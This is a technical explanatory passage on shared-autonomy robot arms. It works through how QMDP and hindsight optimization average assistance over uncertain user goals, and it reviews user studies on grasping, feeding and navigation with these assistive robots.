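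*Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that used sampling. Participants wore a hand exoskeleton and learned to steer a cursor with their finger joints. Early in each attempt, the system could vibrate one fingertip to suggest moving that finger more. The hidden state was the learner's skill, which the model divided into seven levels. The system sampled a skill level from its belief, then chose a finger using the policy for that level.

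Kamboj and colleagues call this procedure QMDP, but it uses the same action values without averaging them. Suppose a nudge to the thumb is best for beginners, a nudge to the index finger is best for advanced learners, and a nudge to the middle finger is nearly as good for both. If the system cannot tell which kind of learner it has, averaging would select the middle finger. Sampling would usually select one of the other two and be wrong about half the time, though the published policy includes some deliberate randomness and would occasionally pick the middle finger too. The study compared the system with a simpler nudging rule and with no nudges, so it does not measure what averaging would have added. Unlike a fixed goal, skill also changes during training, partly because of the nudges.

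### Where hedging ends

At (0,4), the hand is level with both goals and two moves from each. West has an action value of 2 if the goal is A and 4 if it is B, so it scores 4 − 2p, and east scores 2 + 2p. Waiting scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, because QMDP assumes that the robot will know the goal one step later. Waiting scores lower than west when p is below 0.75 and lower than east when p is above 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the robot waits when p is between 0.25 and 0.75 and otherwise moves towards the more likely goal.

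Neither a best-guess rule nor a sampling rule would ever wait here, because both treat one goal as known and choose the optimal action for it, and a robot that knows the goal has no reason to stand still. Averaging over the goals can select an action that is second best for every goal.

The limits of 0.25 and 0.75 come from the costs. If waiting cost 0.1, the robot would wait for any p between 0.05 and 0.95. If waiting cost 1 or more, the robot would have no reason to wait. QMDP calculates its confidence threshold from the costs of a delay and a wrong move, whereas an engineer building a predict-then-act system has to choose one. QMDP also applies the threshold only where the goals require different movements.

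The robot may not need to wait when the hand reaches (0,4). Suppose that p starts at 0.5 and the user gives one push per move. As before, a left push has probability 0.8 if the user wants A and 0.3 if the user wants B. After four moves north, the user has given four pushes. If two were left and two were right, which happens in about 21 per cent of runs, p is 0.37 and the belief is still between the two limits. In the other 79 per cent, the robot turns towards a goal without stopping. It turns the wrong way in about 6 per cent of all runs.

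The robot gets these four pushes during moves it had to make anyway. If it stood at (0,0) to collect them, it would incur a penalty of 2 for the same evidence. Hedging therefore gives the robot time to infer the goal. QMDP does not count this as a benefit when it compares actions, and chooses north only because going north involves no detour.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues describe the same waiting behaviour in assistants more generally. They note that when the belief is very uncertain, averaging the action values will often lead the assistant to choose "noop", the action of doing nothing, because it at least does not harm the user's progress. On the grid, uncertainty has this effect at (0,4) but not at (0,0), where the hand can move without risk even if p is exactly 0.5.

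The score of 2.5 depends on the user making the goal clear during the wait. If one more push leaves p at 0.6, the robot scores waiting at 2.5 again and incurs another penalty of 0.5. If the user gave no input, the robot would keep waiting indefinitely.

### Plotting assistance against confidence

Javdani and colleagues plotted the amount of assistance against the robot's confidence for both situations in their 2015 paper and again in later work. With two goals, they define confidence as the higher probability minus the lower one, so it is 0 when the goals are equally likely and 1 when the robot is certain. When the hand is directly between the goals, assistance starts at zero and rises linearly with confidence. When both goals lie ahead of the hand, the robot moves forward even at zero confidence.

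The plot for the midpoint rises gradually, while the grid robot switches abruptly from waiting to moving when p passes 0.75. The difference comes from the actions available to each robot. A real arm can move by any amount in any direction, and Javdani and colleagues make it follow the slope of the averaged cost, so it moves faster where the slope is steeper.

This result is easy to reproduce if each goal's cost is the straight-line distance to it. Each goal's slope is an arrow of length 1 pointing at that goal, and the robot's command is the belief-weighted average of the arrows. At (0,4), one arrow points west and the other points east. They cancel when p is 0.5, and otherwise leave an arrow whose length equals the confidence. At (0,0), both arrows point mostly north. Their sideways parts cancel at zero confidence, but their northward parts add up, so the average still has a length of 0.89.

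| Position of the hand | Assistance at confidence 0 | Assistance at confidence 0.5 | Assistance at confidence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 |
| (0,2) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1 |
| (0,3) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1 |
| (0,4) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

On a real arm, then, hedging fades gradually as the hand approaches the point where the goals' directions separate. The hand's direction also changes gradually. At (0,0) with p = 0.6, the averaged arrow points about six degrees west of north, so the hand already moves slightly towards A.

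In the last row of the table, the robot gives help in proportion to its confidence, much like a blending controller. Javdani and colleagues write that when the hand is between two goals, one can interpret their method's output as a blend of user input and robot autonomy based on confidence. But blending applies the same reduction everywhere, including at (0,0), where the robot could have given almost full help.

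### Averaging when no more information will come

A planner can average costs over the goals without making QMDP's assumption that the robot is about to learn the goal. Hauser's planner also averages over the whole belief, but it assumes the opposite, that no further inputs are coming, as described in the previous section.

On the grid, this assumption removes the reason for going north first. A robot that will never learn the goal has to try one location and, if that is wrong, go on to the other. Trying A first takes 6 moves, plus 4 more if the goal is B, for an average of 6 + 4(1 − p), whether the robot goes north or west first. Keeping both goals within easy reach helps only if the robot expects to find out which one it needs. Under this assumption, the robot would also never wait at (0,4), because it expects to learn nothing by waiting.

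Hauser's planner does compromise between goals, but for a different reason. According to Javdani and colleagues, it measures cost by squared distance so that it can calculate each goal's contribution separately and plan quickly. The belief-weighted average of squared distances is lowest at the belief-weighted average of the goals' positions, so if we ignore obstacles and speed limits, the planner steers towards that position. When p is 0.5, that position is (0,4), so the hand goes north, as it does under QMDP. When p is 0.6, it is (−0.4,4).

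The average position may be empty. If the user wants one of two cups at opposite ends of a table, the robot's hand heads for the space between them. This does little harm as long as the robot keeps updating its belief and replanning, as Hauser's system does, because the average position moves towards the right cup as evidence comes in.

Hauser (2012), in *Recognition, Prediction, and Planning for Assisted Teleoperation of Freeform Tasks*, first presented the system for a robot arm that moves in six dimensions, which a user controls with an ordinary two-dimensional computer mouse. The system estimates the type of task, such as reaching for a fixed target or following a moving path, along with details such as the target's position. In simulations, the arm reached fixed targets faster and followed moving ones more closely than it did with comparable methods. The system can handle targets anywhere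 in a continuous space, whereas the QMDP robot in the grid considers a short list of goals. However, Hauser's fast calculation depends on a squared-distance cost, while Javdani and colleagues can use any cost for which they can compute a cost-to-go.

### Reducing help when the robot is unsure

Some systems average over the goals but give that average less weight when the belief is uncertain, which can cancel the hedging. The controller in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* plans ten steps ahead, holding the belief fixed. It adds up the squared distances to all the goals, weighted by their probabilities, and multiplies the total by one minus the normalized entropy of the belief. Normalized entropy measures how evenly the belief spreads over the goals, from 0 when the robot is certain to 1 when all the goals are equally likely. The controller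 then adds the squared distance to the position that the user commands, multiplied by the normalized entropy.

When A and B are the only candidates and p = 0.5, the normalized entropy is 1, so the controller gives no help at (0,0), even though both goals lie to the north. At p = 0.6 the entropy is still 0.97. If we again ignore obstacles and speed limits, the hand then goes where the user directs it, with a pull of about 3 per cent towards the average goal.

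The experiments used six goals instead of two, which changes the result. Suppose the user's inputs have ruled out four items and left the other two equally likely. Normalized entropy falls to 0.39, so the pull towards the average position rises to 61 per cent. This is useful if the two remaining items are next to each other. If they are at opposite ends of the container, the controller pulls just as strongly towards the space between them, because entropy depends only on the probabilities.

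In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) present a theorem that seems to support reducing help in this way. Their system uses a form of blending in which a neural network sets γ, the weight on an expert command, based on the full belief and the surroundings. The theorem states that the best γ falls as the entropy of the belief rises.

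This result cannot hold in every case. If γ has the same effect on the outcome whichever goal the user has, its average effect does not depend on the belief, so the best γ stays constant. The proof assumes that a more concentrated belief makes extra assistance more valuable. This is plausible when the goals call for different help, as at (0,4), but at (0,0) the robot can give nearly full assistance without knowing anything about the goal. Also, γ controls only the strength of the expert command, so the system can hedge only if that command already suits several goals.

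A second theorem by Farhadi and colleagues, which fits the grid better, concerns the loss from using one value of γ for all goals when each goal has its own best value. The loss grows with the square of the differences between these values and is zero if they are all equal. For two equally likely goals with best values of 0.2 and 0.8, the shared choice is 0.5, which is 0.3 away from each. With best values of 0.4 and 0.6, the distance is 0.1, and the loss is one-ninth as large if the goals are equally sensitive to errors in γ.

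This quantity measures how much is lost by not knowing the goal, since the formula compares the shared choice with the choice of an assistant that knows it. Farhadi and colleagues instead describe it as the advantage over a system that acts on its best guess. That advantage behaves similarly. It is also zero when every goal calls for the same help, and when the goals are equally sensitive, it grows with the square of the difference between the best-guess value and the shared one.

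### Overlap between goals

Whether one action can help with both goals depends on where the goals are. If A is moved to (−6,0) and B to (6,0), each is still six moves from the start, but north now leads away from both and scores 8. West scores 8 − 2p, east scores 6 + 2p and waiting scores 6.5, so the robot waits from the beginning whenever p is between 0.25 and 0.75. The belief, the distances and the costs of moving are unchanged, but no move is now good for both A and B.

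An action can help with several goals when the routes to them overlap, even if the goals are far apart. For example, a robot in the hallway may have to go through the same door to reach either of two cupboards at opposite ends of a kitchen. Goals that are close together can still require opposite routes, as when a glass partition separates two cups a few centimetres apart. QMDP takes account of this because its action values come from planned routes, provided that the planner's model includes the door and the partition.

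Some of an arm's movements can also help with several goals while others cannot. If two cups stand side by side with their handles facing opposite ways, the hand can move towards both but cannot rotate to suit both. Javdani and colleagues show this in a grasping trial. Before the user gives any input, the hand moves by itself to the position with the lowest average cost. The user then pushes forward and left, which makes the objects in those directions more probable goals. The hand rotates to grasp a particular object only when that object's probability dominates the others.

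Fern and colleagues describe more formally where goals diverge. They draw the best sequence of actions for each goal from the same starting point and merge the shared parts into a tree. In the original grid, if the user always goes north first, the tree has a trunk of four moves and one fork at (0,4).

They then calculate a number called the tree's rank. The end of each branch has rank 0. A fork takes the highest rank among its branches, plus one if two of them tie for that rank. The length of a shared stretch does not affect the rank. The original grid has rank 1, and four goals that split into two pairs and then split again have rank 2.

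Fern and colleagues prove that this rank equals the smallest worst-case regret an assistant can achieve in a simplified class of assistance problems, where neither the user nor the environment behaves randomly. Regret is how much worse the assistant does than one that knows the goal. In these problems, the shared part of the route adds no regret, however little the assistant knows about the goal, and all regret comes from the forks.

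## How does the method run on a robot arm?

The assistance system that Javdani and colleagues built works out a new movement for the robot's hand 50 times a second. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Read the joystick.
2. Update the belief about the user's goal.
3. Compute the action values for each goal.
4. Move the hand in the direction in which their belief-weighted average falls fastest.

A cycle can take at most 20 milliseconds. Javdani (2017) describes the system in detail in the doctoral thesis *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, and notes that general POMDP solvers for continuous movements took several seconds to choose one action. That delay would make the arm feel unresponsive.

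The robot needs a list of goals before the first cycle. In the feeding task, it moves to where its wrist camera can see the plate and locates the bites of food. In a simpler grasping task, the goals are a canteen, a block and a glass on a table.

The state x is the hand's pose (its position and orientation). The software converts each joystick reading into the velocity the hand would have without assistance. Throughout this section, we use an invented example in which a glass stands 30 cm straight ahead of the hand and a canteen 30 cm to its right. A full push on the joystick moves the hand at 10 cm per second.

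### A cost based on distance

The system uses one cost function both to predict the goal and to assist with it. If d is the distance from the hand to a target pose, the cost of each second is

- α when d is greater than δ
- α d/δ when d is δ or less

The cost is constant until the hand comes within a distance δ of the target, then falls linearly to zero. Javdani chose this shape after observing that people move quickly and steadily when far from an object and slow down near it to line up the hand.

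With such a simple cost, the computer can find the cost-to-go from a formula, without value iteration. Suppose the hand moves straight to the target at speed v. The part of the trip outside δ lasts (d − δ)/v seconds and costs α per second. The last part lasts δ/v seconds and costs α/2 per second on average. Adding the two gives

V(d) = (α/v)(d − δ/2) when d is greater than δ

V(d) = α d²/(2δv) when d is δ or less

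The robot moves down the slope of this cost-to-go, so it helps more strongly where the slope is steeper. The table shows the cost-to-go and its slope for α = 1, v = 10 cm per second and δ = 10 cm, with the slope given as a fraction of its highest value.

| Distance to the target | Cost-to-go | Strength of the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 2.5 | 1 |
| 20 cm | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 cm | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 cm | 0.125 | 0.5 |
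| 2 cm | 0.02 | 0.2 |

When the hand is more than 10 cm from the target, the pull is the same at every distance, so the hand moves steadily. Within 10 cm, the pull weakens in proportion to the remaining distance. Javdani chose this because users may want to adjust the final pose themselves. Someone who wants to hold the hand 2 cm to one side of the target still has to keep pushing against a fifth of the full assistance.

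Javdani calls the hand-written cost function a baseline and "by no means the best cost function". It doesn't account for obstacles, so the cost-to-go is the same for a glass on an empty table and a glass behind a vase.

### Updating the belief

To use Bayes' rule, the system needs the probability of each joystick input under each goal. It takes this from maximum entropy inverse optimal control, a model in which a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. In the simplified form that runs on the arm,

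P(u | x,g) is proportional to exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x,u))

Here Q_g(x,u) is the cost if the user's input u moves the hand and the user then continues optimally to g. Q_g(x,u) − V_g(x) is the detour described in the previous section, computed for the user's input. An input with no detour has the highest likelihood, and each unit of detour divides the likelihood by about 2.7.

The full model uses "soft" costs-to-go, which account for every path the user might follow. Computing them for continuous motion is too slow, so Javdani and colleagues replace them with ordinary costs-to-go, using an approximation from Dragan and Srinivasa.

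In the example, pushing straight ahead for one second is no detour for someone who wants the glass, but it wastes about a second for someone who wants the canteen. The detour for the canteen is therefore about 1, and its likelihood relative to the glass is 0.37. This raises the belief in the glass from 0.50 to 0.73. A single cycle covers a fiftieth of that second and raises the belief from 0.50 to 0.505.

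### Why the robot's own motion is not evidence

Many prediction methods use only the hand's starting and current positions to estimate how efficient the path so far would be for each goal. This is a sensible shortcut when the user makes all the movements, but with assistance, the robot makes some of them. If the robot already favours the glass, it moves the hand towards it, and the method then counts that movement as a sign that the user wants the glass.

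The effect can be large. Suppose the belief in the glass is 0.60 and the user lets go of the joystick. The robot follows the averaged pull of the two objects, which points slightly more towards the glass. If a path-based predictor updates the belief once a second, the belief rises to 0.65, then 0.75, then 0.88 over three seconds without any input from the user.

To prevent this, Javdani and colleagues leave out the robot's movements and multiply only the probabilities of the user's inputs, each calculated at the position where the user gave it. In the same example, the belief stays at 0.60 while the hand is more than 10 cm from both objects, because the cost function gives doing nothing the same value whichever object the user wants.

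A weaker form of the feedback can remain near a target. Javdani points out that if the user stays near one target, probability shifts to that goal automatically, because waiting there has a lower cost for that goal than for the others. But the robot may have brought the hand there. When the belief that the user wants the glass is 0.60, the averaged pull moves the hand to a point 6.7 cm from the glass, where the weakened pull of the glass balances the pull of the canteen. If the software treats an untouched joystick as an input of zero, one second at that point raises the belief to 0.68, and the hand creeps closer. This is reasonable if the user is content with what the robot is doing, but a user who is distracted or slow to react gives the same input.

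### What will the user do next?

The action value for a goal depends on everything that happens until the task is done, and the user will probably keep moving the joystick during that time. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) describe three ways to handle this later input.

The first option is to sample possible futures. The computer draws the user's next input from the prediction model, works out how the robot would respond, and repeats these steps until the task ends. It does this many times and averages the costs. This is the standard QMDP calculation for the problem, but it is slow. A ten-second task has 500 cycles, so 100 sampled futures for each of three goals require 150,000 simulated steps, which the computer would have to finish within one 20-millisecond cycle.

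The second is to assume that the user will always give the most likely input. This requires only one simulated future per goal, which reduces the work in this example to 1,500 steps, but the estimate then depends heavily on that single prediction being accurate.

The third is to assume that the user will stop giving inputs and the robot will finish the task alone. The computer then has no user to simulate and only has to evaluate the distance formula for each goal. The experiments on the arm used this method because it is fast. It also computes the action values without a model of how the user will behave, so errors in that model cannot affect them, though they can still affect the belief, which depends on the model.

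In practice the user keeps giving inputs, and because the robot assumes otherwise, it fails to anticipate two things. The first is conflict with the user. Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa explain in *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy* that a planner has to predict the user's inputs to avoid movements that the user will fight. A robot that expects no more inputs cannot foresee this resistance. It can respond only after the user pushes back, and only through the change in its belief about the user's goal.

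The other is the difference between what is hard for the user and what is hard for the robot. Turning the fork may require the user to switch joystick modes, while moving it forward may not. A helper with limited time should turn the fork first and leave the easy part to the user. If the robot plans as though it will do everything itself, it has no reason to turn the fork first.

Javdani's thesis adds a fourth option, which is to assume that the user will finish the task without help. This does account for the user's difficulties, but calculating the cost-to-go then requires the user model. The computer can do this calculation efficiently in advance when the states and actions are discrete.

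The thesis also tests a way to predict conflict. In an online game, 55 people steered a robot through a grid with two control modes, one for left and right and one for up and down. Switching modes caused a delay, and the system could help only by switching for them. One version of the system assumed that users ignore its assistance. The other learned how each person reacted to the assistance and simulated a few steps of both the person's and its own actions before choosing.

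The average cost was 35.7 without assistance, 18.8 with the simpler version and 18.1 with the learned model. The learned model thus lowered the cost by only about 4 per cent compared with the simpler version, but it reduced the rate of clashes considerably, from 0.057 to 0.033. A clash occurs when the system and the user switch modes at the same moment and cancel each other out. The game does not show how much the assumption that the robot takes over worsens performance on an arm, because a system that can only switch modes cannot finish the task alone. Both versions had to use the fourth option for their long-term estimates.

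### Goals with many targets

A person who wants a ball usually doesn't care exactly how the robot grasps it. Javdani and colleagues give an example with 16 grasp poses for one ball. The ball is the goal, and each pose is a target that would satisfy the user.

The robot averages over goals because only one of them is right and it doesn't know which. Any of the 16 poses will do, so it picks the one that is easiest to reach. If it treated the poses as separate goals and averaged over them, the help would often cancel out. For example, when the hand is midway between a grasp on the left of the ball and one on the right, the two pulls would add up to nothing.

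The first theorem in the 2015 paper makes this exact. Write V_κ(x) for the cost-to-go to target κ, and let x′ be the pose that the hand reaches after action a. If motion is deterministic, then

V_g(x) = min_κ V_κ(x)

Q_g(x,a) = Q_κ*(x,a), where κ* is the target with the lowest V_κ(x′)

In the theorem, each step has the cost defined for whichever target has the lowest cost-to-go after that step. The goal's cost-to-go cannot be higher than the lowest cost-to-go among its targets, because the robot can always head for that target. The proof that it cannot be lower works backwards from the end of the task. If the result holds after the next step, then that step's cost plus the remaining cost-to-go equals the action value for a single target, and no action value is lower than the lowest cost-to-go among the targets.

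For the ball, the computer evaluates the distance formula 16 times and keeps the lowest result. With three objects of 16 grasp poses each, it would need 48 evaluations per cycle. Without the theorem, the programmer would have to solve a separate planning problem for each object.

The result doesn't hold if the arm's motion is random. Suppose the hand is 10 units from each of two grasps, one on its left and one on its right, and a bump is about to knock it 2 units left or right with equal probability. If the robot commits to one grasp now, it will have to move 8 or 12 units, an average of 10. If it waits until after the bump, it can choose the nearer grasp and move only 8. The minimum over targets is 10, which is too high because it leaves out the benefit of choosing later. Javdani's later version of the theorem, in which the user's inputs also move the arm, requires the user's behaviour to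 be deterministic too. Assuming that the robot takes over meets this condition, because every future user input is then zero.

Prediction needs a different rule. The robot can decide which grasp it will aim for, but it doesn't know which one the user has in mind, so it has to add up the probabilities of all of them. Doing so leads to a soft minimum:

softmin_κ V_κ(x) = −log Σ_κ exp(−V_κ(x))

If two targets have costs of 2 and 5, the soft minimum is 1.95, close to the ordinary minimum of 2. If both have a cost of 2, the soft minimum falls to 1.31, because the user now has two likely ways to reach the goal.

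Having 16 grasps doesn't automatically make a ball a more likely goal than a cup with one, because the input probability depends on the difference between V and Q. If all 16 grasps are equally good before and after a push, the soft minimum lowers both V and Q by log 16, or about 2.8, so their difference doesn't change. The number of grasps affects the prediction only when a push makes some of them better than others.

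### From the slope to a movement

In the last step, the robot chooses a velocity from a continuous range. It usually cannot find the exact best one in time, so it approximates the averaged cost by its slope at the current pose and moves in a direction that lowers the cost.

With a belief of 0.73 in the glass, the averaged pull is 0.73 forward and 0.27 to the right. If full assistance is 10 cm per second, the robot adds 7.3 cm per second forward and 2.7 to the right. The user's full push forward adds another 10, so the hand moves forward at 17.3 cm per second and drifts to the right at 2.7. A user who wants the glass can correct the drift with a small push to the left or wait for the belief to rise. At a belief of 0.95, the drift is 0.5 cm per second.

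The 2015 paper describes the last step differently. Only the robot's command a moves the arm, and the cost includes a penalty, (a − u)², for departing from the user's command u. (The paper first converts the joystick reading into a robot command, which u stands for here.) If s is the slope of the averaged cost, the robot minimizes

s a + (a − u)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives s + 2(a − u) = 0, so

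a = u − s/2

For instance, if u is 3 and the slope is −2, the best command is 4, which is the user's 3 plus a downhill step of 1 that doesn't depend on u. Javdani's thesis drops the penalty and lets both the user's and the robot's commands move the arm. According to a footnote there, the two formulations are identical once the cost is replaced by its slope.

The arm carries out the user's full command and adds the assistance to it, whereas blending scales down the user's command as the robot's share grows. However, the assistance does not weaken when the user pushes against it, unless the push also changes the robot's belief about the goal. If the robot has the right goal but approaches it from a side the user dislikes, the two can keep working against each other all the way to the object.

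### What the model takes for granted

The system depends on the assumptions that the user's goal is on the robot's list, that this goal stays the same throughout the task, and that the user acts as though there were no assistance.

If the list of goals omits what the user wants, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals. If a user reached for a spoon between the glass and the canteen, the method would pull the robot's hand towards one or the other.

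A change of mind is less serious but takes time to correct. After the user pushes towards the glass for three seconds, the odds favour the glass by about 20 to 1. If the user then decides on the canteen, they have to push towards it for about three seconds just to make the odds even again, and for most of that time the robot is helping with the wrong object.

The third assumption affects both prediction and assistance. Some users let the robot do most of the work once they have seen it move, so they give fewer inputs and the robot has less evidence about their goal. The robot also misses opportunities to use routes that are difficult by joystick but easy for the robot. Javdani notes that a user who relies on assistance could take such a route, and a system that modeled this reliance might choose one. The ideal model would be a cooperative game in which the user and the robot learn about each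 other, but solving such games for continuous movements is impractical.

### Letting the list of goals change

The kitchen system that Fu and colleagues describe removes the first assumption and relaxes the second. It treats assistance as a particle filter, which keeps a set of weighted guesses, or particles, about something hidden and revises both the guesses and their weights. Here, each particle is a possible goal. Javdani's system is a special case in which the robot lists the possible goals once and then revises only their weights.

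A language model receives a description of the scene and of the goals that the user has already completed or rejected, and proposes what the user might want next. The software sends it many requests in parallel and groups the answers that mean the same thing. To decide when it has enough, it estimates the chance that another answer would match an existing group:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed only once) / (number of proposals)

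If three of 20 proposals are goals that came up only once, coverage is 0.85 and the software examines more answers. It stops when coverage reaches 0.95, then discards the goals that still have only one proposal. A goal's starting probability is its share of the remaining proposals. For example, if the user has just opened the oven, putting food in it may come up often and therefore start with a high probability.

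After that, the update resembles the one on Javdani's arm. A goal becomes more probable when the user pushes in the direction the robot would move to reach it. Fu and colleagues also cap every probability at 0.95, so a user who changes their mind never has to overcome odds of more than 19 to 1. If the user's inputs fit none of the goals, the language model uses this information in its next proposals.

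The assistance is more cautious than Javdani's. The robot gives no help until one goal has a probability above 0.8, so it does not hedge between goals. It then contributes only 10 per cent of the motion, so that the user can always override it.

Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks that it had not been told about in advance. They succeeded about as often as with an unassisted joystick and took about as long, but spent less of that time operating the joystick. Eleven of the 12 preferred it to unassisted control and to two recent systems built on large pretrained models. Neither of those systems averages over goals as QMDP does, so the study does not show whether hedging would help when the list of goals keeps changing.

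## What happened when people used it?

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their collaborators tested hindsight optimization in three studies with real robot arms. People used it to grasp objects, spear food and wrap gifts beside a robot. Each study compared it with a predict-then-act controller, among other alternatives, so the results show what people gain or lose when a robot hedges between possible goals instead of waiting until it is confident of one. No study included a robot that solved the hidden-goal problem more accurately than QMDP, so the results can't show how close QMDP comes to the best possible assistance.

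### Grasping

In the 2015 study by Javdani and colleagues, ten people with experience in robotics, none of whom had used this system, picked up a canteen, a block and a glass with a robot arm. One joystick moved the hand horizontally, a second moved it up and down, and a button closed the fingers. Each person picked up every object once with hindsight optimization and once with blending, for a total of 60 recorded trials. Half of the participants used blending first. The experimenters did not explain either method, but people could tell them apart at once because only hindsight optimization helped from the starting position.

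Participants finished faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and gave less joystick input (p = 0.021). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were really equal. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

Participants noticed that they were faster with hindsight optimization, but they felt more in control with blending. When they rated whether they would like to use each system on a scale from 1 to 7, blending averaged 4.90 and hindsight optimization 4.10. On a direct comparison, where 1 meant blending, 4 meant no preference and 7 meant hindsight optimization, the average was 2.90. Neither result was significant. The direct comparison average was about two standard errors below neutral, which suggests a preference for blending, but ten people were too few to establish it.

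The joystick recordings help explain why people disagreed. Some who preferred hindsight optimization let the arm move mostly on its own and pushed the joystick only to steer it to the right object. One of them never pushed along the axis that led towards all three objects, because the arm was already going that way.

People who preferred blending often gave inputs that opposed the arm's motion. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues also calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the goal, and the person's inputs sometimes opposed those actions too. Knowing the goal would not have ended the conflict, because the robot was approaching the right object in a way the person did not want. This person still finished faster than with blending.

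Both systems used the same goal predictions, which makes the comparison fairer. But the blending system did not base its confidence on those predictions. It used

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest target and D is a cut-off. If D were 20 cm, a hand 30 cm from the glass would get no help even with a belief of 0.99 that the user wanted the glass. Some of the time saved may therefore come from helping at a distance, which a controller could also do for a single goal. The study doesn't separate this from the benefit of averaging over goals.

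### Feeding

In their 2017 paper, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues reported a feeding study with results more favourable to hindsight optimization. The 23 participants speared bites of food with the kind of arm described in the first section, using four control methods: the joystick alone, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy.

With blending, the goal estimate was too uncertain for the system to help 69 per cent of the time, and help began after 29.4 seconds on average. With hindsight optimization, people finished the task in 18.5 seconds on average, about 11 seconds less than blending took to start helping. They also ranked hindsight optimization above blending (p = 0.006).

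Early help mattered because the hard part of the task came first. The user had to turn the fork before spearing anything, which is slow with the joystick. Every bite required much the same turn, so the robot could start turning the fork at once, before it was clear which bite the user wanted.

A predict-then-act controller performs worst in this phase. If every goal requires the same turn, turning the fork gives no evidence about which bite the user wants, so the robot's belief doesn't change. The evidence comes when the fork moves towards one bite and away from the others. By then the user has already turned the fork without help, and the robot can assist only with the easier part. The same problem will occur in any task whose difficult steps are the same for every goal.

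The study also showed a failure that averaging cannot prevent. In one trial, the robot had the wrong location for a bite of food. The user tried to move the fork to the food, but the robot kept pulling it back. The robot's belief covers only which bite the user wants, so the user's input could not correct the bite's location. With the joystick alone, the user could have moved the fork to the food.

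People may have liked the method more here than in the grasping study because they needed it more. In the grasping study, the two joysticks controlled all three directions of movement at once, so nobody had to keep switching modes. This explanation fits Dragan and Srinivasa's earlier finding that people want aggressive assistance mainly on hard tasks. But the two studies also differed in their participants and their questions about preferences, so task difficulty is only a likely explanation.

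### A less favourable test in 2025

The method has since become a baseline for newer controllers. *Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a learned controller, RT-V2, and with no assistance. Twenty-six novices steered a simulated robot around obstacles with four arrow keys, completing 20 trials with each method. Their destination was one of several possible goals, and the robot could drive through the others.

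Nineteen people preferred RT-V2, six preferred no assistance and one preferred hindsight optimization. Participants described hindsight optimization as "too aggressive" and felt less in control with it than with no assistance (p = 0.002). They were also no more successful with it, reaching the goal in 94.2 per cent of trials, compared with 94.6 per cent without assistance and 97.3 per cent with RT-V2.

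This is a poor result, but the baseline differed from Javdani and colleagues' system. The baseline added three velocities: the user's command, a belief-weighted pull towards the goals, and a push away from nearby obstacles. In narrow passages, the push sometimes made the robot bounce from side to side, and participants then overcorrected. That problem is unrelated to how the robot handles an unknown goal.

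Other problems involved the goals. The robot sometimes pulled people towards a wrong goal near the right one. When they drove through one goal to reach another behind it, the robot often tried to hold them at the first.

For example, suppose one goal is 5 metres ahead and another is 10 metres ahead in the same direction. Both pulls point forward at first, so the robot gives full help. Once the robot passes the nearer goal, that goal pulls it back. If the belief in the nearer goal is 0.7, the net pull is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of full strength in the wrong direction. The user's earlier inputs could not have prevented this, because driving straight ahead was right for either goal.

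Two details of the baseline probably made the problem worse. It pulls with the same strength at every distance, while the arm's assistance fades over the last few centimetres. It also infers the goal partly from the robot's past positions, which may have caused the feedback that Javdani and colleagues took care to avoid.

RT-V2 also had trouble with wrong goals. In 2.7 per cent of trials, people failed to reach the goal within 100 key presses, in some cases because the controller trapped the robot around a wrong goal. But it gave little help far from goals and obstacles, and more when the robot was about to hit something or reach its predicted goal. People in this study thus preferred a controller that often gave little help, the opposite of the feeding result. Driving with arrow keys was already easy, so early help was less useful than it was with the fork.

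### Speed and the feeling of control

Some participants in both the grasping study and the 2025 study complained that the robot seemed to have a mind of its own. Wrong guesses about the goal may be part of the cause, and better prediction would fix those. But people can also lose the feeling of control when the robot has identified their goal correctly.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) tested this with 24 people who guided a robot arm to an object. The robot always had the right goal and blended its command with the user's in fixed proportions that ranged from no assistance to full autonomy. It moved only while the user pushed the joystick. After some trials, participants rated statements, including one about whether they felt they were controlling the arm's movement.

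Users gave lower ratings as the robot's share of control rose. They tended to feel more in control when paths were longer and less efficient (correlation 0.52). Giving the robot more control shortened the path but also left the user with less, so this correlation doesn't mean that efficiency itself bothers people. In some trials where the robot had a large share, the path was nearly direct and the rating was still above neutral, so a designer may not have to give up much of either.

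In a second part of the study, participants set the robot's share of control themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near one half in 54 per cent of trials, near full autonomy in 20 per cent and at no assistance in only 5 per cent. The dial started at one half, and in two-thirds of trials people never changed it during the task, so the 54 per cent may reflect the starting position more than a preference.

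Collier and colleagues used blending, so their results bear on hindsight optimization only indirectly. The results suggest that some users would be dissatisfied even if the robot solved the hidden-goal problem perfectly. The cost in the robot's planning problem measures progress towards the goal, but a user may also care about who does the moving. The 2015 system penalized departures from the user's command, but the robot still moved without waiting for input.

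The people who most need such arms may value control even more. Collier and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks, either with manual control or with full autonomy. Autonomy took significantly less effort and, according to Javdani and colleagues, about as long, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Collier and colleagues also cite a study of robot-assisted feeding in which participants tended to prefer methods that took more effort but left them in control.

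Practice may change these opinions. One person in the grasping study disliked hindsight optimization at first and came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Three participants in the study by Song and colleagues thought they might have chosen it with more practice. Both studies were too short to test whether practice changes people's preferences.

### Wrapping gifts beside a robot

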